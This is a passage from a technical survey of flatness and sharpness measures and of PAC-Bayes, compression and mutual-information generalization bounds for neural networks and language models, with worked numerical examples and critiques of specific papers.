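At a minimum, a smooth, invertible change of parameters multiplies G and H by the same factors, which cancel inside the trace. The trace therefore stays the same under rescaling and under the more general changes of parameters in Dinh and colleagues' broader objection.

G has no inverse in the cases that motivated the repair, because moving along a rescaling direction doesn't change the predictions and so has zero length under G. Dinh and colleagues had already noted this, but Ahmed and colleagues assume that G is invertible. S_R can also fail to reflect sharpness. In the two-weight model, treating the squared error as Gaussian noise with variance 1 makes G equal to H at every minimum. Whenever the two matrices are equal and invertible, S_R equals the number of weights, however steep the surface is.

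In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues keep only the diagonal of each matrix and add a small constant to the entries of G to avoid dividing by values near zero, so the measured values are only approximately invariant. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, S_R was about 500 times the ordinary trace at all three batch sizes, and the two measures ranked the networks identically. They attribute this nearly constant ratio to a Fisher matrix that is about the same in every direction, but an added constant much larger than the Fisher entries would have the same effect. Their generalization bound has S_R in the denominator, so it gets weaker as S_R falls, contrary to their conclusion that it favours flat minima.

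Miyagawa removes the symmetries before measuring curvature by treating all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point. In the two-weight model, that point is the product u = ab. The loss is ½(u − 1)², and its curvature with respect to u is 1 regardless of the individual values of a and b. But we still have to choose how to measure distance between different functions. If we used v = u/10 as the coordinate instead, the curvature would be 100. Miyagawa fixes a metric, and the resulting flatness depends on that choice.

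### The scale of the classifier

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a number above 1 makes it more confident without changing any predicted class. As that number grows, the loss and its curvature both shrink towards zero. Making a sharpness measure invariant to rescalings that preserve the network's outputs doesn't solve this problem, because multiplying only the last layer changes those outputs.

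In the two-class example, changing the class weights from (1, −1) to (5, −5) raises the probability of the favoured class from 0.88 to 0.99995. Relative flatness falls from 0.42 to 0.0045, and the trace form of adaptive sharpness falls by the same factor, about 92. Neither measure violates a symmetry of the network by changing, since the rescaling changes the output probabilities. But the error rate stays the same, so a measure meant to predict the error rate should not change either.

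In *Flatness is a False Friend*, Granziol (2020) infers from this effect that weight decay should produce sharper solutions under cross-entropy because it keeps the weights small, even though it usually improves generalization. He found this pattern in logistic regression and in several kinds of neural network on MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes.

Andriushchenko and colleagues deal with the scale by normalizing the logits, a method they take from Tsuzuku and colleagues. For each example, they divide the logits f₁, …, f_K by their standard deviation across the K classes:

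f̃ᵢ = fᵢ / √((1/K) · Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²),

where f̄ is the average logit. The logits (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10) both become about (2.83, 0.71, 0.71), so enlarging the last layer no longer affects the loss or the sharpness. The cost is that normalization discards real differences in confidence. Two networks with the same normalized logits have the same error rate, but if one is far more confident in its mistakes, its population cross-entropy is much higher. Normalized sharpness is therefore better suited to predicting error rates than gaps in loss.

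### The shape of the Hessian spectrum

One can also ignore the overall size of the curvature and look at how unevenly it is spread over directions. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, take the Hessian of a single layer and divide each eigenvalue by their sum, which gives fractions pᵢ that add up to 1. Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy of these fractions:

−H_α = −(1/(1 − α)) · log Σ pᵢ^α,

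where α is positive and not equal to 1. (This α is a setting of the measure, unrelated to the rescaling factor.) Larger values of α give more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

With α = 2, a layer with curvatures 4 and 4 has a Rényi sharpness of −0.69, and a layer with curvatures 7 and 1 has −0.25, so the second is sharper. Multiplying both curvatures in either layer by 1,000 doesn't change its Rényi sharpness. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies its Hessian by a single factor, so the measure is invariant to layer-wise rescaling. But Rényi sharpness isn't sharpness in the original sense, since a valley can be extremely steep in every direction and still count as flat. Zhang and colleagues argue that unevenness in the curvatures is what matters for generalization, and they support this with bounds and strong measured correlations.

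The invariance of Rényi sharpness does not extend to rescaling single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with one weight each and curvatures 4 and 4. Doubling the first neuron's weight and halving the weight applied to its output preserves the function but changes the curvatures to 1 and 4. The Rényi sharpness rises from −0.69 to −0.39. The original objection therefore still applies within a layer. Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness handle this case better.

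### Soft rank and the Takeuchi criterion

Soft rank comes from a classical formula for the generalization gap, which we can derive by extending the tilted-surface example to many weights. Let w* be the minimum of the population loss, H its Hessian there, and δ = w − w*. Near w*, the population loss is ½δᵀHδ above its minimum. The training loss differs from the population loss by roughly a random tilt −gᵀδ. If C is the covariance of the gradient on a single example, then g has covariance C/n.

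Training ends at δ = H⁻¹g. The population loss there is ½gᵀH⁻¹g above its value at w*, and the training loss is the same amount below its own value at w*. The gap is therefore gᵀH⁻¹g on average, which comes to

Tr(CH⁻¹)/n.

This is the penalty in the Takeuchi information criterion. For fixed gradient noise C, higher curvature makes the penalty smaller, so the formula seems to favour sharp minima.

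But noise and curvature are not independent when the loss is a negative log-probability, as cross-entropy is. Shoham and colleagues show that C, H and the Fisher matrix coincide if the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and if its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its output. The criterion then becomes

Tr(HH⁻¹)/n = d/n,

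where d is the number of weights. With a single weight, the expected gap is 1/n whether the curvature is 1 or 100. The steeper valley resists the tilt more, but the tilt is also stronger, and the two effects cancel exactly. The scale of the curvature has dropped out, leaving the parameter count that the older Akaike criterion uses.

A parameter count is of little use for networks with more weights than training examples. Weight decay changes the result. A penalty of (γ/2)‖w‖² adds γ to the curvature in every direction, and for small γ the expected gap becomes approximately the soft rank divided by n, where

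soft rank = Tr(H(H + γI)⁻¹) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ).

A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above γ and almost 0 if its curvature is far below. With γ = 0.01, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.0001 give a soft rank of 2.00. Doubling all three curvatures doubles the trace but raises the soft rank only to 2.01. In the two-weight model, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), and both values approach 1 as γ goes to zero.

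Shoham and colleagues tested this on small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on three image datasets, using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. Soft rank, computed from the training data alone, had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the generalization gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the top eigenvalue. Part of this advantage may come from the weight decay γ, which appears in the formula for soft rank but not in the other two. Weight decay varied between the networks and can affect the gap directly.

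Real networks are often miscalibrated. If C is still roughly proportional to the Fisher matrix F, the gap is approximately the soft rank times Tr(C)/Tr(F), divided by n. The ratio Tr(C)/Tr(F) compares the size of the model's errors with the uncertainty in its predictions. In an overfitted network, this ratio approaches zero on the training data, because the network makes almost no errors there. On new data it can be very large if the network makes confident mistakes. The ratio can't be estimated reliably from the training set, so soft rank alone can badly understate the gap of an overconfident network.

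## PAC-Bayes bounds: how curvature enters a guarantee

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the population loss of a network whose weights carry random noise. It holds for all but a small fraction of randomly drawn training sets. The bound weakens as the distribution of the noisy weights moves away from the prior, a reference distribution chosen before training. Once the prior is specified, one can calculate how much low curvature improves the guarantee. *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to work by Shawe-Taylor, Williamson and McAllester in the late 1990s.

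### McAllester's bound

Call the prior P and the distribution of the noisy weights after training Q. Write L(Q) and R(Q) for the average training loss and population loss of networks drawn from Q. If the loss on every example lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − ε over the training set, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ L(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/ε)) / (2(n − 1))].

The KL divergence here uses natural logarithms, so it is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, derive this form from a slightly tighter one.

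The standard proof has three steps.

1. Pick weights w without looking at the training data. The training loss L(w) is then an average of n independent losses with mean R(w), so a large gap is very unlikely. More precisely, the average of exp(2(n − 1) · gap²) over training sets is at most n, counting negative gaps as zero.
2. The same limit holds on average for weights drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the P-average of this exponential is at most n/ε for all but a fraction ε of training sets.
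3. For any function φ of the weights, the Q-average of φ is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of exp(φ). Taking φ = 2(n − 1) · gap² bounds the average squared gap under Q, and a square root gives the theorem.

The prior has to be fixed in advance because the first step treats weights drawn from P as independent of the training data, which would be false if P had been chosen using that data. If someone set P equal to Q after training, the KL divergence would be zero, and with 50,000 examples and ε = 0.05 the formula would limit the gap to about 0.012. That limit would be wrong for a network that has memorized random labels in ten classes, which has a training error of 0% and an expected error of 90% on new data. P may depend on the architecture, the initial weights or a separate dataset, while Q may depend on the training data in any way.

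### From Gaussian noise to the trace

To bring in curvature, let Q be the trained weights w plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each weight. Let P be Gaussian noise of the same width around the initial weights w₀. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

The training loss of the noisy network is L(w) plus the average-case sharpness at radius σ, which for small σ at a minimum is σ² · trace(H)/2. Writing D for the distance ‖w − w₀‖, dropping the small logarithmic term and replacing n − 1 by n gives

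R(Q) ≤ L(w) + σ² · trace(H)/2 + D/(2σ√n).

More noise makes the last term smaller, because two wide Gaussians overlap more than two narrow ones. A flat minimum allows more noise for the same rise in loss.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ³ = D/(2√n · trace(H)). At this value the two added terms sum to

(3/2) · (trace(H) · D² / (4n))^(1/3).

With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives the following results.

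| Trace | Squared distance | Best σ | Loss increase from noise | Distance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The optimized bound grows as the cube root of the trace, so reducing the trace from 10 to 2 lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.24, a factor of only 1.7. Halving the bound requires an eightfold reduction in the trace.

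The prior also has width σ and can't depend on the trained network, so σ can't be optimized freely. Dziugaite and Roy fix a grid of possible prior widths in advance and divide the failure probability ε among the grid points, giving the j-th point a share of 6ε/(π²j²), so that all the bounds hold at once. Using the hundredth point adds about 9.7 nats to the numerator, which is negligible next to the KL divergence of about 7,400 nats in the first row of the table.

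The quadratic approximation is a bigger problem. In a network with a million weights, noise of 0.16 per weight has a total length of about 165, whereas the distance from the initial to the trained weights is only 20. I wouldn't expect second derivatives at the minimum to describe the surface that far away. The bound doesn't need them, because one can estimate the average loss increase at the chosen σ directly by sampling noise. This average increase is the finite-radius sharpness that belongs in the guarantee, and the trace is a convenient approximation to it.

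### Sharpness comes paired with distance

The optimized formula depends on the trace and the squared distance only through their product. A network with a fifth of the curvature therefore gets no better guarantee if its squared distance is five times as large, as the first and third rows of the table show. Using other priors in the same derivation gives other measures of complexity, but one always appears alongside the sharpness.

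According to Cheng and colleagues, a 2017 study by Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks trained on true and random labels with training sets of different sizes. Sharpness alone failed to explain the differences in generalization, but adding the norm of the weights helped. Jiang and colleagues later used formulas from PAC-Bayes theory to combine sharpness and norm into single scores. On an averaged version of Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, these reached 0.360 with average-case sharpness and 0.398 with worst-case sharpness. Removing the norm made little difference. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since a valid bound need not rank networks correctly.

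Adding a distance term doesn't remove the rescaling problem either. In the model f(x) = abx, with the prior centred on zero, the product of trace and squared distance is 4 at (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (10, 0.1). The bound is therefore almost 14 times as large at the second point, even though the function is the same. It is still valid there, and since McAllester's inequality holds for every Q at once, we can rescale the trained network to (1, 1) before computing the bound.

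### What the guarantee covers

R(Q) is the population loss averaged over noisy copies of the trained network. The trained network, which is the one people deploy, has probability zero under the distribution of those copies, so the theorem does not directly bound its loss. Suppose the population loss is 0.9 in a tiny region around the trained weights and 0.1 everywhere else, and 1% of the noisy copies land in that region. Then R(Q) is 0.108, so a bound of 0.2 on R(Q) would be correct even though the trained network has a loss of 0.9.

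To transfer the guarantee to the trained network, authors usually assume that

R(w) ≤ E[R(w + δ)],

meaning that noise doesn't lower the average population loss. For small noise, this roughly requires the Hessian of the population loss to have a non-negative trace at w. Zhang and colleagues expect the condition to hold for the final solution in practice, though not for arbitrary weights. That seems plausible for a network that generalizes well, since its weights should be near a minimum of the population loss. It is less obvious for an overfitted network, which is the case a guarantee is supposed to rule out. Held-out data can test the condition, but anyone with held-out data can also estimate the population loss of the trained network directly.

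### The bound behind sharpness-aware minimization

The best-known bound with worst-case sharpness is the one that motivates SAM. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, state it informally as

R(w) ≤ max L(w + δ) + h(‖w‖²/ρ²),

where the maximum is over all δ of length at most ρ and h is an increasing function. The left side is the loss of the trained network, without noise. The step from the noisy network to this one relies on the assumption above, which the informal statement includes among its "technical conditions". *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) spells it out in a footnote and suggests that it should hold for solutions found by SAM.

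PAC-Bayes theory first gives a bound in terms of the average loss under Gaussian noise, and worst-case sharpness enters only at the end of the argument. If the noise has standard deviation σ slightly below ρ/√d in each of the d weights, the noise vector is almost always shorter than ρ, so the average loss is at most about the maximum loss within the ball of radius ρ. Replacing the average with this maximum keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer worst-case to average-case sharpness as an explanation of generalization.

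The loss of precision can be enormous. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) derives a version in which the trace gives way to d times the top eigenvalue. Its main terms, for a loss between 0 and 1, are

d · σ² · λ_max/2 + (1/(2√n)) · √[d · ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(dσ²))].

Suppose a network has a million weights, 50,000 training examples, a squared weight norm of 400 and a top Hessian eigenvalue of 1. With ρ = 0.05, the default Foret and colleagues recommend, and σ = ρ/√d, the sharpness term is only about 0.001, but the complexity term is about 7.7. No choice of ρ brings the sum below about 6, so the bound is vacuous for a loss that can't exceed 1. If the same network's Hessian had a trace of 10, the average-case formula would give 0.41, again assuming the quadratic approximation holds.

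Foret and colleagues note that h depends heavily on the details of the proof, and they replace it with ordinary weight decay, so they don't minimize the bound itself. The theorem motivates the training method, but it doesn't prove that a network trained with SAM generalizes better than one trained without it. Experiments have to show that.

### Two recent bounds with sharpness in them

Several papers have put the newer, rescaling-invariant measures of sharpness into PAC-Bayes bounds. A useful check is how much of such a bound's value depends on sharpness.

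Zhang and colleagues prove a bound with the Rényi entropy H_α, which measures how evenly a layer's curvature is spread over directions. For a large layer it is approximately

R(w) ≤ L(w) + ρ²/2 + √[(−½H_α + ln(2√n/ε) + C) / (2(n − 1))],

plus a small approximation error. For a layer of a million weights, H_α lies between 0 and ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8, so the entropy term can change the numerator by at most 6.9 nats. With 50,000 examples, this moves the bound by at most √(6.9/100,000) ≈ 0.008. If the rest of the numerator is large, the effect is much smaller. At 10,000 nats, for instance, it is about 0.0001.

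This calculation also assumes that C is the same for all the networks one compares. In the proof, Q is uniform on an ellipsoid around the minimum, inside which the loss rises by at most about ρ²/2, and P is uniform on a large ball that contains it. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of their volumes, which equals a constant plus ½ ln det(H). If pᵢ are the eigenvalues divided by their sum, then

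ln det(H) = d · ln trace(H) + Σ ln pᵢ ≤ d · ln trace(H) − H_α.

Zhang and colleagues absorb the trace term into C. For a million weights, a 1% increase in the trace adds about 5,000 nats, over 700 times the range of the entropy term. They justify leaving the trace term out by rescaling the layer of each network until the trace reaches a common value. But rescaling also moves the weights, and a single prior ball must be large enough to contain all the rescaled solutions. Each doubling of its radius adds about 693,000 nats, enough by itself to raise a bound that starts near zero by 2.6.

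The inequality in the proof also reverses the effect of even curvature on the bound. For a fixed trace, the determinant is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so even curvature raises the exact term ½ ln det(H). For example, this term is 1.39 for a layer with curvatures 4 and 4, but 0.97 for a layer with curvatures 7 and 1, so the exact bound is lower for the uneven layer. After the replacement, with α = 2, the term −½H_α is −0.35 for the even layer and −0.12 for the uneven one, so the looser bound is lower for the even layer. The theorem therefore gives very little support to the idea that even curvature causes good generalization. The correlations that Zhang and colleagues measured are separate evidence.

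The Fisher-metric bound has a more basic problem. Ahmed and colleagues limit the gap to

√[(1/(2n)) · (d²/(σ₀² · S_R · λ_min(G)) + ln(1/ε))],

where S_R is their sharpness measure, σ₀ is the width of the prior and λ_min(G) is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. In a network with rescaling symmetry, λ_min(G) is zero, so the bound is infinite. Without that symmetry, the eigenvalue would still have to be implausibly large. Take a million weights, 50,000 examples and σ₀ = 1, and let G equal H, so that S_R is also a million. The bound then falls below 1 only if the smallest eigenvalue is at least about 10, which would make the trace of G at least ten million.

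The derivation doesn't establish the formula either. It simplifies the KL divergence using the inequality x − 1 − ln x ≤ x, with x = σ²/σ₀². This inequality is false when x is below about 0.37. At x = 0.01 the left side is 3.6, so for a million weights the proof replaces 1.8 million nats with 5,000. The inequality drops the −ln x term, which makes the divergence grow as the noise narrows and is the reason flatness helps in the Gaussian derivation. Without it, both remaining terms grow with σ, so the bound would be smallest with no noise, and sharpness would drop out. Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless report a positive optimal noise level and continue from there.

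### The first non-vacuous bound for a modern network

Dziugaite and Roy set out to calculate a PAC-Bayes bound for an actual network. They trained networks on a two-class version of MNIST, using many more weights than training examples. Standard bounds based on network size or weight norms were vacuous in this setting.

Dziugaite and Roy started from a method that Langford and Caruana had applied to networks with two hidden units. It measures how far each weight can move before the training error rises noticeably, then adds noise in proportion. This fails in large networks, where most weights have almost no effect on their own. Dziugaite and Roy instead gave each weight its own noise level and used SGD to adjust the weights and noise levels together, starting from the trained network and minimizing the bound itself. Because classification error is flat almost everywhere and so has no useful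 gradient, they replaced it with a smooth upper bound during this search.

For the final calculation they used the tighter form of the theorem, which limits the KL divergence between two coins with biases L(Q) and R(Q):

KL(L(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/ε))/(n − 1).

If the training error is zero and the right side is 0.1, this form limits the population error to 9.5%, whereas the square-root form limits it to 22%.

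The resulting bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%, compared with 50% for random guessing and a bound of about 3% from held-out data. They proved that the noisy networks had learned something general, but left most of their accuracy unexplained. The method also showed large regions of low training error near the SGD solutions. However, the bounds don't isolate the contribution of flatness, because the search also moved the weights and the distance from the prior matters just as much. They also don't show that SGD will find such regions in other settings.

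### Compression bounds for language models

Compression bounds replace Gaussian noise with rounding. Fix a code before training in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give every network with a K-bit codeword a prior probability of 2^(−K). If Q puts all its probability on one network, then KL(Q‖P) = K · ln 2. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

R(w) ≤ L(w) + √[(K · ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / (2n)].

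This guarantee covers a single network without noise, but that network is the compressed one.

Tolerance to rounding takes the place of flatness here, as it did in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument. If the allowed values of each weight are a distance s apart, the rounding errors have a variance of about s²/12 and raise the training loss by about s² · trace(H)/24. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces modern bounds of this kind to Arora and colleagues (2018), who linked a network's robustness to perturbations with its description length, and to Zhou and colleagues (2019).

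For small datasets, ordinary rounding isn't nearly enough. A million weights at 4 bits each take about 2.8 million nats, and with 50,000 examples the penalty is 5.3. Language models are a better case because they train on more tokens (words or pieces of words) than they have weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. The usual loss, the negative log-probability of the next token, has no upper limit, so they used prediction smoothing, which mixes a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions.

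Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, tightened the bound by taking the variance of the loss into account. In the simplified form that Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use, the penalty is

C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C,

where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures the variation in the loss, and C is essentially the length of the code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. At 4 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, a standard ratio for efficient training, C is about 0.14. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the penalty is then about 2.0 nats per token plus 0.37 · Σ, whereas uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats. One also has to add the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

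Flatness affects that last quantity, which Finzi and colleagues found shrinks as models grow. In compute-optimal training, the number of weights per training token stays fixed, but larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a given number of bits, and their losses vary less, so the guaranteed gap shrinks too. They link this tolerance of rounding to the spectrum of the Hessian, so this is probably the clearest case of a flatness-like property improving a non-vacuous bound at scale.

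But rounding a network's weights can greatly overstate the information in them. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model with billions of random initial weights that trains on only a few examples. The random seed and the examples could describe the model briefly, but rounding would still take at least about one bit per weight. Their method describes the training process instead. A student model proposes batches of text using random numbers that anyone can reproduce, and a teacher model trained on real data picks one. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only the teacher's choice. Each step adds about KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) bits to the code, where Qₜ and Pₜ are the teacher's and student's distributions over batches. Anyone with the code can repeat the student's training exactly without the teacher.

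This code takes about 1 bit per weight for efficiently trained language models, and less for larger ones. At 1 bit per weight, the same penalty formula gives about 0.64 nats plus 0.19 · Σ. The bounds for billion-parameter models are the best so far. They apply to the student, so to cover an ordinary model, one has to distill it into a student and accept some difference between the two. The code also never gets shorter during training, even if the student forgets what it learned earlier.

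Other non-vacuous bounds from 2026 vary widely in strength. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses and obtains a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. This is barely non-vacuous, since uniform guessing gives 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37. Bounds for further-trained models still rely on quantization. Examples include *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) and *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (ddkang), which gives a bound for a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning and quantized to about 2.3 bits per weight.

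For pretraining, Qiu and colleagues compared their bound with an idealized one that assumes 4-bit quantization causes no loss of accuracy, which in effect treats the network as perfectly flat with respect to 4-bit rounding. The idealized bound was competitive for small models trained on a great deal of data, but weaker for large, efficiently trained ones. So the tightest current guarantee for these models depends on how much information the student model took in during training, not on the curvature around the final weights.

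## Mutual-information bounds for SGD and the noisy copy of the training run

A mutual-information bound limits the generalization gap in terms of how much information the final weights contain about the training set. A PAC-Bayes bound requires choosing a prior and holds however the weights were found. Mutual information instead depends on the training algorithm and the data distribution, so it might help explain why SGD's solutions in particular generalize. Several researchers have tried to include flatness in that explanation.

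### Xu and Raginsky's bound

The basic result comes from Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*:

gap ≤ √(2R² · I(W; S)/n).

Here the gap is an average over random training sets and training runs, and the information is in nats. R is a constant, unrelated to the population loss R(w), that describes how much the loss varies between examples. Write X for the loss on a random example minus its mean. The loss is sub-Gaussian with constant R if

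E[exp(λX)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2)

for every number λ and every setting of the weights. Roughly, large deviations from the mean are as rare as for a Gaussian with standard deviation R. A loss between a and b always satisfies the condition with R = (b − a)/2.

For a loss between 0 and 1, R is ½. If the weights carry 5,000 nats of information about 50,000 examples, the generalization gap is at most √(2 · ¼ · 5,000/50,000) ≈ 0.22.

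The proof compares the trained weights with weights from a run on an independent training set. The independent weights have the same average loss on S as on fresh data, so the gap is the change in average loss on S when we replace the trained weights with the independent ones. The inequality in the last step of McAllester's proof limits this change to at most I/λ + λR²/(2n) for any positive λ, and choosing the λ that minimizes this expression gives the bound.

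Positive and negative gaps could cancel in the average, so Xu and Raginsky also bound the average absolute gap. This adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the information term. Their guarantee for individual runs is much weaker because it divides the information by the permitted failure probability, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds depend on that probability only through its logarithm.

### The best possible prior

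Mutual information is the average KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound under the best possible prior. Write Q_S for the distribution of the final weights after training on S, and P_W for their overall distribution across training sets. For any prior P fixed in advance, Xu and Raginsky use the identity

average of KL(Q_S‖P) = I(W; S) + KL(P_W‖P).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when P equals P_W.

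In the earlier example, where a weight always ends at 0 after one training set and at 1 after the other, the best prior is (½, ½). It gives 1 bit, which equals the mutual information, while a prior of (¾, ¼) gives 1.21 bits.

Mutual-information bounds avoid the looseness that a badly chosen prior causes, but nobody can compute the best prior for a real network, since that would require retraining on every possible training set. One therefore has to replace the mutual information with an upper bound that is easier to estimate.

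### Why the information can be infinite

For SGD, the mutual information between the weights and the training data can be infinite, as Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, and the bound is then vacuous. Consider a model with one weight, which training sets to the average of n numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each further decimal place of the weight reveals more about the numbers, without limit. Choosing the batches at random doesn't solve the problem, because there are only finitely many ways to choose them, so the randomness can reduce the mutual information by only a finite amount.

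Computers store weights with finite precision, which limits the mutual information, but too little to give a useful bound. Xu and Raginsky show that the information cannot exceed the entropy of the weights. For a million 32-bit weights, the entropy could be as high as 22 million nats, which would give a bound of about 15 on a loss that can't exceed 1.

Adding noise to the weights makes the information finite. In the one-weight example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ reduces it to ½ ln(1 + 1/(nσ²)) nats. For n = 100, that is 4.6 nats when σ = 0.001 and 0.35 nats when σ = 0.1. Pensia, Jog and Loh used this effect in 2018 to bound the generalization gap for a variant of SGD that adds noise at every step. But noise during training makes the network fit its training data less well, and ordinary SGD doesn't include it.

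### The noisy copy

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add the noise only in the proof.

1. Run SGD as usual for T steps. Alongside it, imagine a copy that starts from the same weights, takes exactly the same steps and adds fresh Gaussian noise after each one. The copy uses the gradients of the real run, so it ends at w + δ, where w is the real run's final weights and δ is the accumulated noise. If each step adds noise of variance σ²/T, the total noise on each weight has standard deviation σ.
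2. Apply Xu and Raginsky's bound to the copy, whose noisy weights carry only finite information.
3. Bound this information step by step. The final weights reveal no more than the copy's whole path does, and the information in the path is the sum of what each step adds. A step adds little if the noise hides how its gradient differs from the gradient that another training set would have given. The earlier formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal width puts a limit on this amount.
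4. Return to the real run by adding the difference between its gap and the copy's.

The copy is an example of an auxiliary trajectory, a perturbed version of the training run that exists only in a proof. Flatness enters in the last step, because

gap of the real run = gap of the copy + E[L(w + δ) − L(w)] − E[R(w + δ) − R(w)].

The first expectation on the right is the average-case sharpness of the training loss, so at a flat minimum the copy can carry a lot of noise with little penalty. The second expectation is the same quantity for the population loss. The penalty therefore depends on the difference in sharpness between the two surfaces, and is zero in a valley that is equally steep on both. To get a bound in terms of training sharpness alone, one has to drop the population term, which is valid if noise doesn't lower the average population loss. The PAC-Bayes arguments make the same assumption.

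In the bound of Neu and colleagues, the information depends on the variance and sensitivity of the gradients along the path. The variance is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient, and the sensitivity is how much the population gradient changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights. For a smooth loss and a single pass over the data, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/3) with small batches and as n^(−1/2) with batches of about √n examples, given suitable step sizes.

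Neu and colleagues point out that this preference for large batches conflicts with experience, since models trained with large batches often generalize worse. They conclude that their results lend only "some minimal credence" to the idea that wide minima generalize well. Their analysis also doesn't explain why SGD would reach such minima.

### The trajectory term and the flatness term

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, tighten the third step. Neu and colleagues compare the real run with a second run that has its own noise. The two runs evaluate their gradients at different weights, so the bound needs a sensitivity term to account for the difference. Wang and Mao remove this term by comparing each gradient with a single average instead.

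Let V_t be the average squared distance between the batch gradient at step t and the average gradient at that step across training sets and runs. Wang and Mao call this the gradient dispersion. For d weights, with the population part dropped and the loss treated as quadratic, their bound becomes

gap ≤ √[(R²d/n) · Σ ln(1 + Tη²V_t/(dσ²))] + σ² · trace(H)/2.

The square root is the trajectory term, and the rest is the flatness term. Since ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the trajectory term is at most

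(R/σ) · √(T · G/n), where G = Σ η²V_t.

More noise shrinks the trajectory term, because it hides more of the differences between gradients. It also increases the flatness term, because the copy ends further up the sides of the valley. As an example, the bound below uses the simpler form of the trajectory term, with a loss between 0 and 1, 50,000 training examples, 10,000 steps, G = 0.1 and a trace of 10.

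| Total noise σ per weight | Trajectory term | Flatness term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The bound concerns averages over all runs, so one can pick the best σ without the grid of prior widths that Dziugaite and Roy needed. At the best σ the bound is

(3/2) · (R² · T · G · trace(H)/n)^(1/3).

With R = ½, this is the optimized PAC-Bayes formula with T · G in place of the squared distance from the initial weights. This replacement can make the bound much looser. If the steps deviate from their averages in unrelated directions, the deviations mostly cancel, and their sum has a squared length of only about G. The bound uses a value T times as large, which would be correct only if all the deviations had the same length and direction.

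Wang and Mao tested the optimized bound on a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST and on AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the width of the networks and the fraction of random labels. The bound followed the trend of the true gap in all four comparisons. It fell as the networks got wider, whereas classical bounds grow with model size. This is decent evidence that the bound as a whole responds to the data and the architecture. It is weaker evidence about flatness, because the gradient noise also changed between these networks.

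Gradient dispersion seems to be related to overfitting. In networks trained on partly random labels, Wang and Mao found that dispersion fell while the network learned useful patterns, rose as the network began to memorize the labels, and then fell again. Shrinking the gradients when they started to grow made the networks memorize much less, but it brought no significant improvement on clean data.

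When Wang and Mao varied the batch size, smaller batches lowered the flatness term, as the usual account of SGD predicts, but raised the trajectory term. Whether a smaller batch lowers the overall bound therefore depends on which change is larger.

### Noise that depends on direction

The bounds so far use a copy with the same amount of noise in every direction, which is wasteful if the loss surface is steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. Neu and colleagues also prove a version in which the noise can have any covariance matrix Σ. It looks only at the final weights W and applies to any learning algorithm. In the slightly tighter form that Peng and colleagues use, with the same simplifications as before, it is

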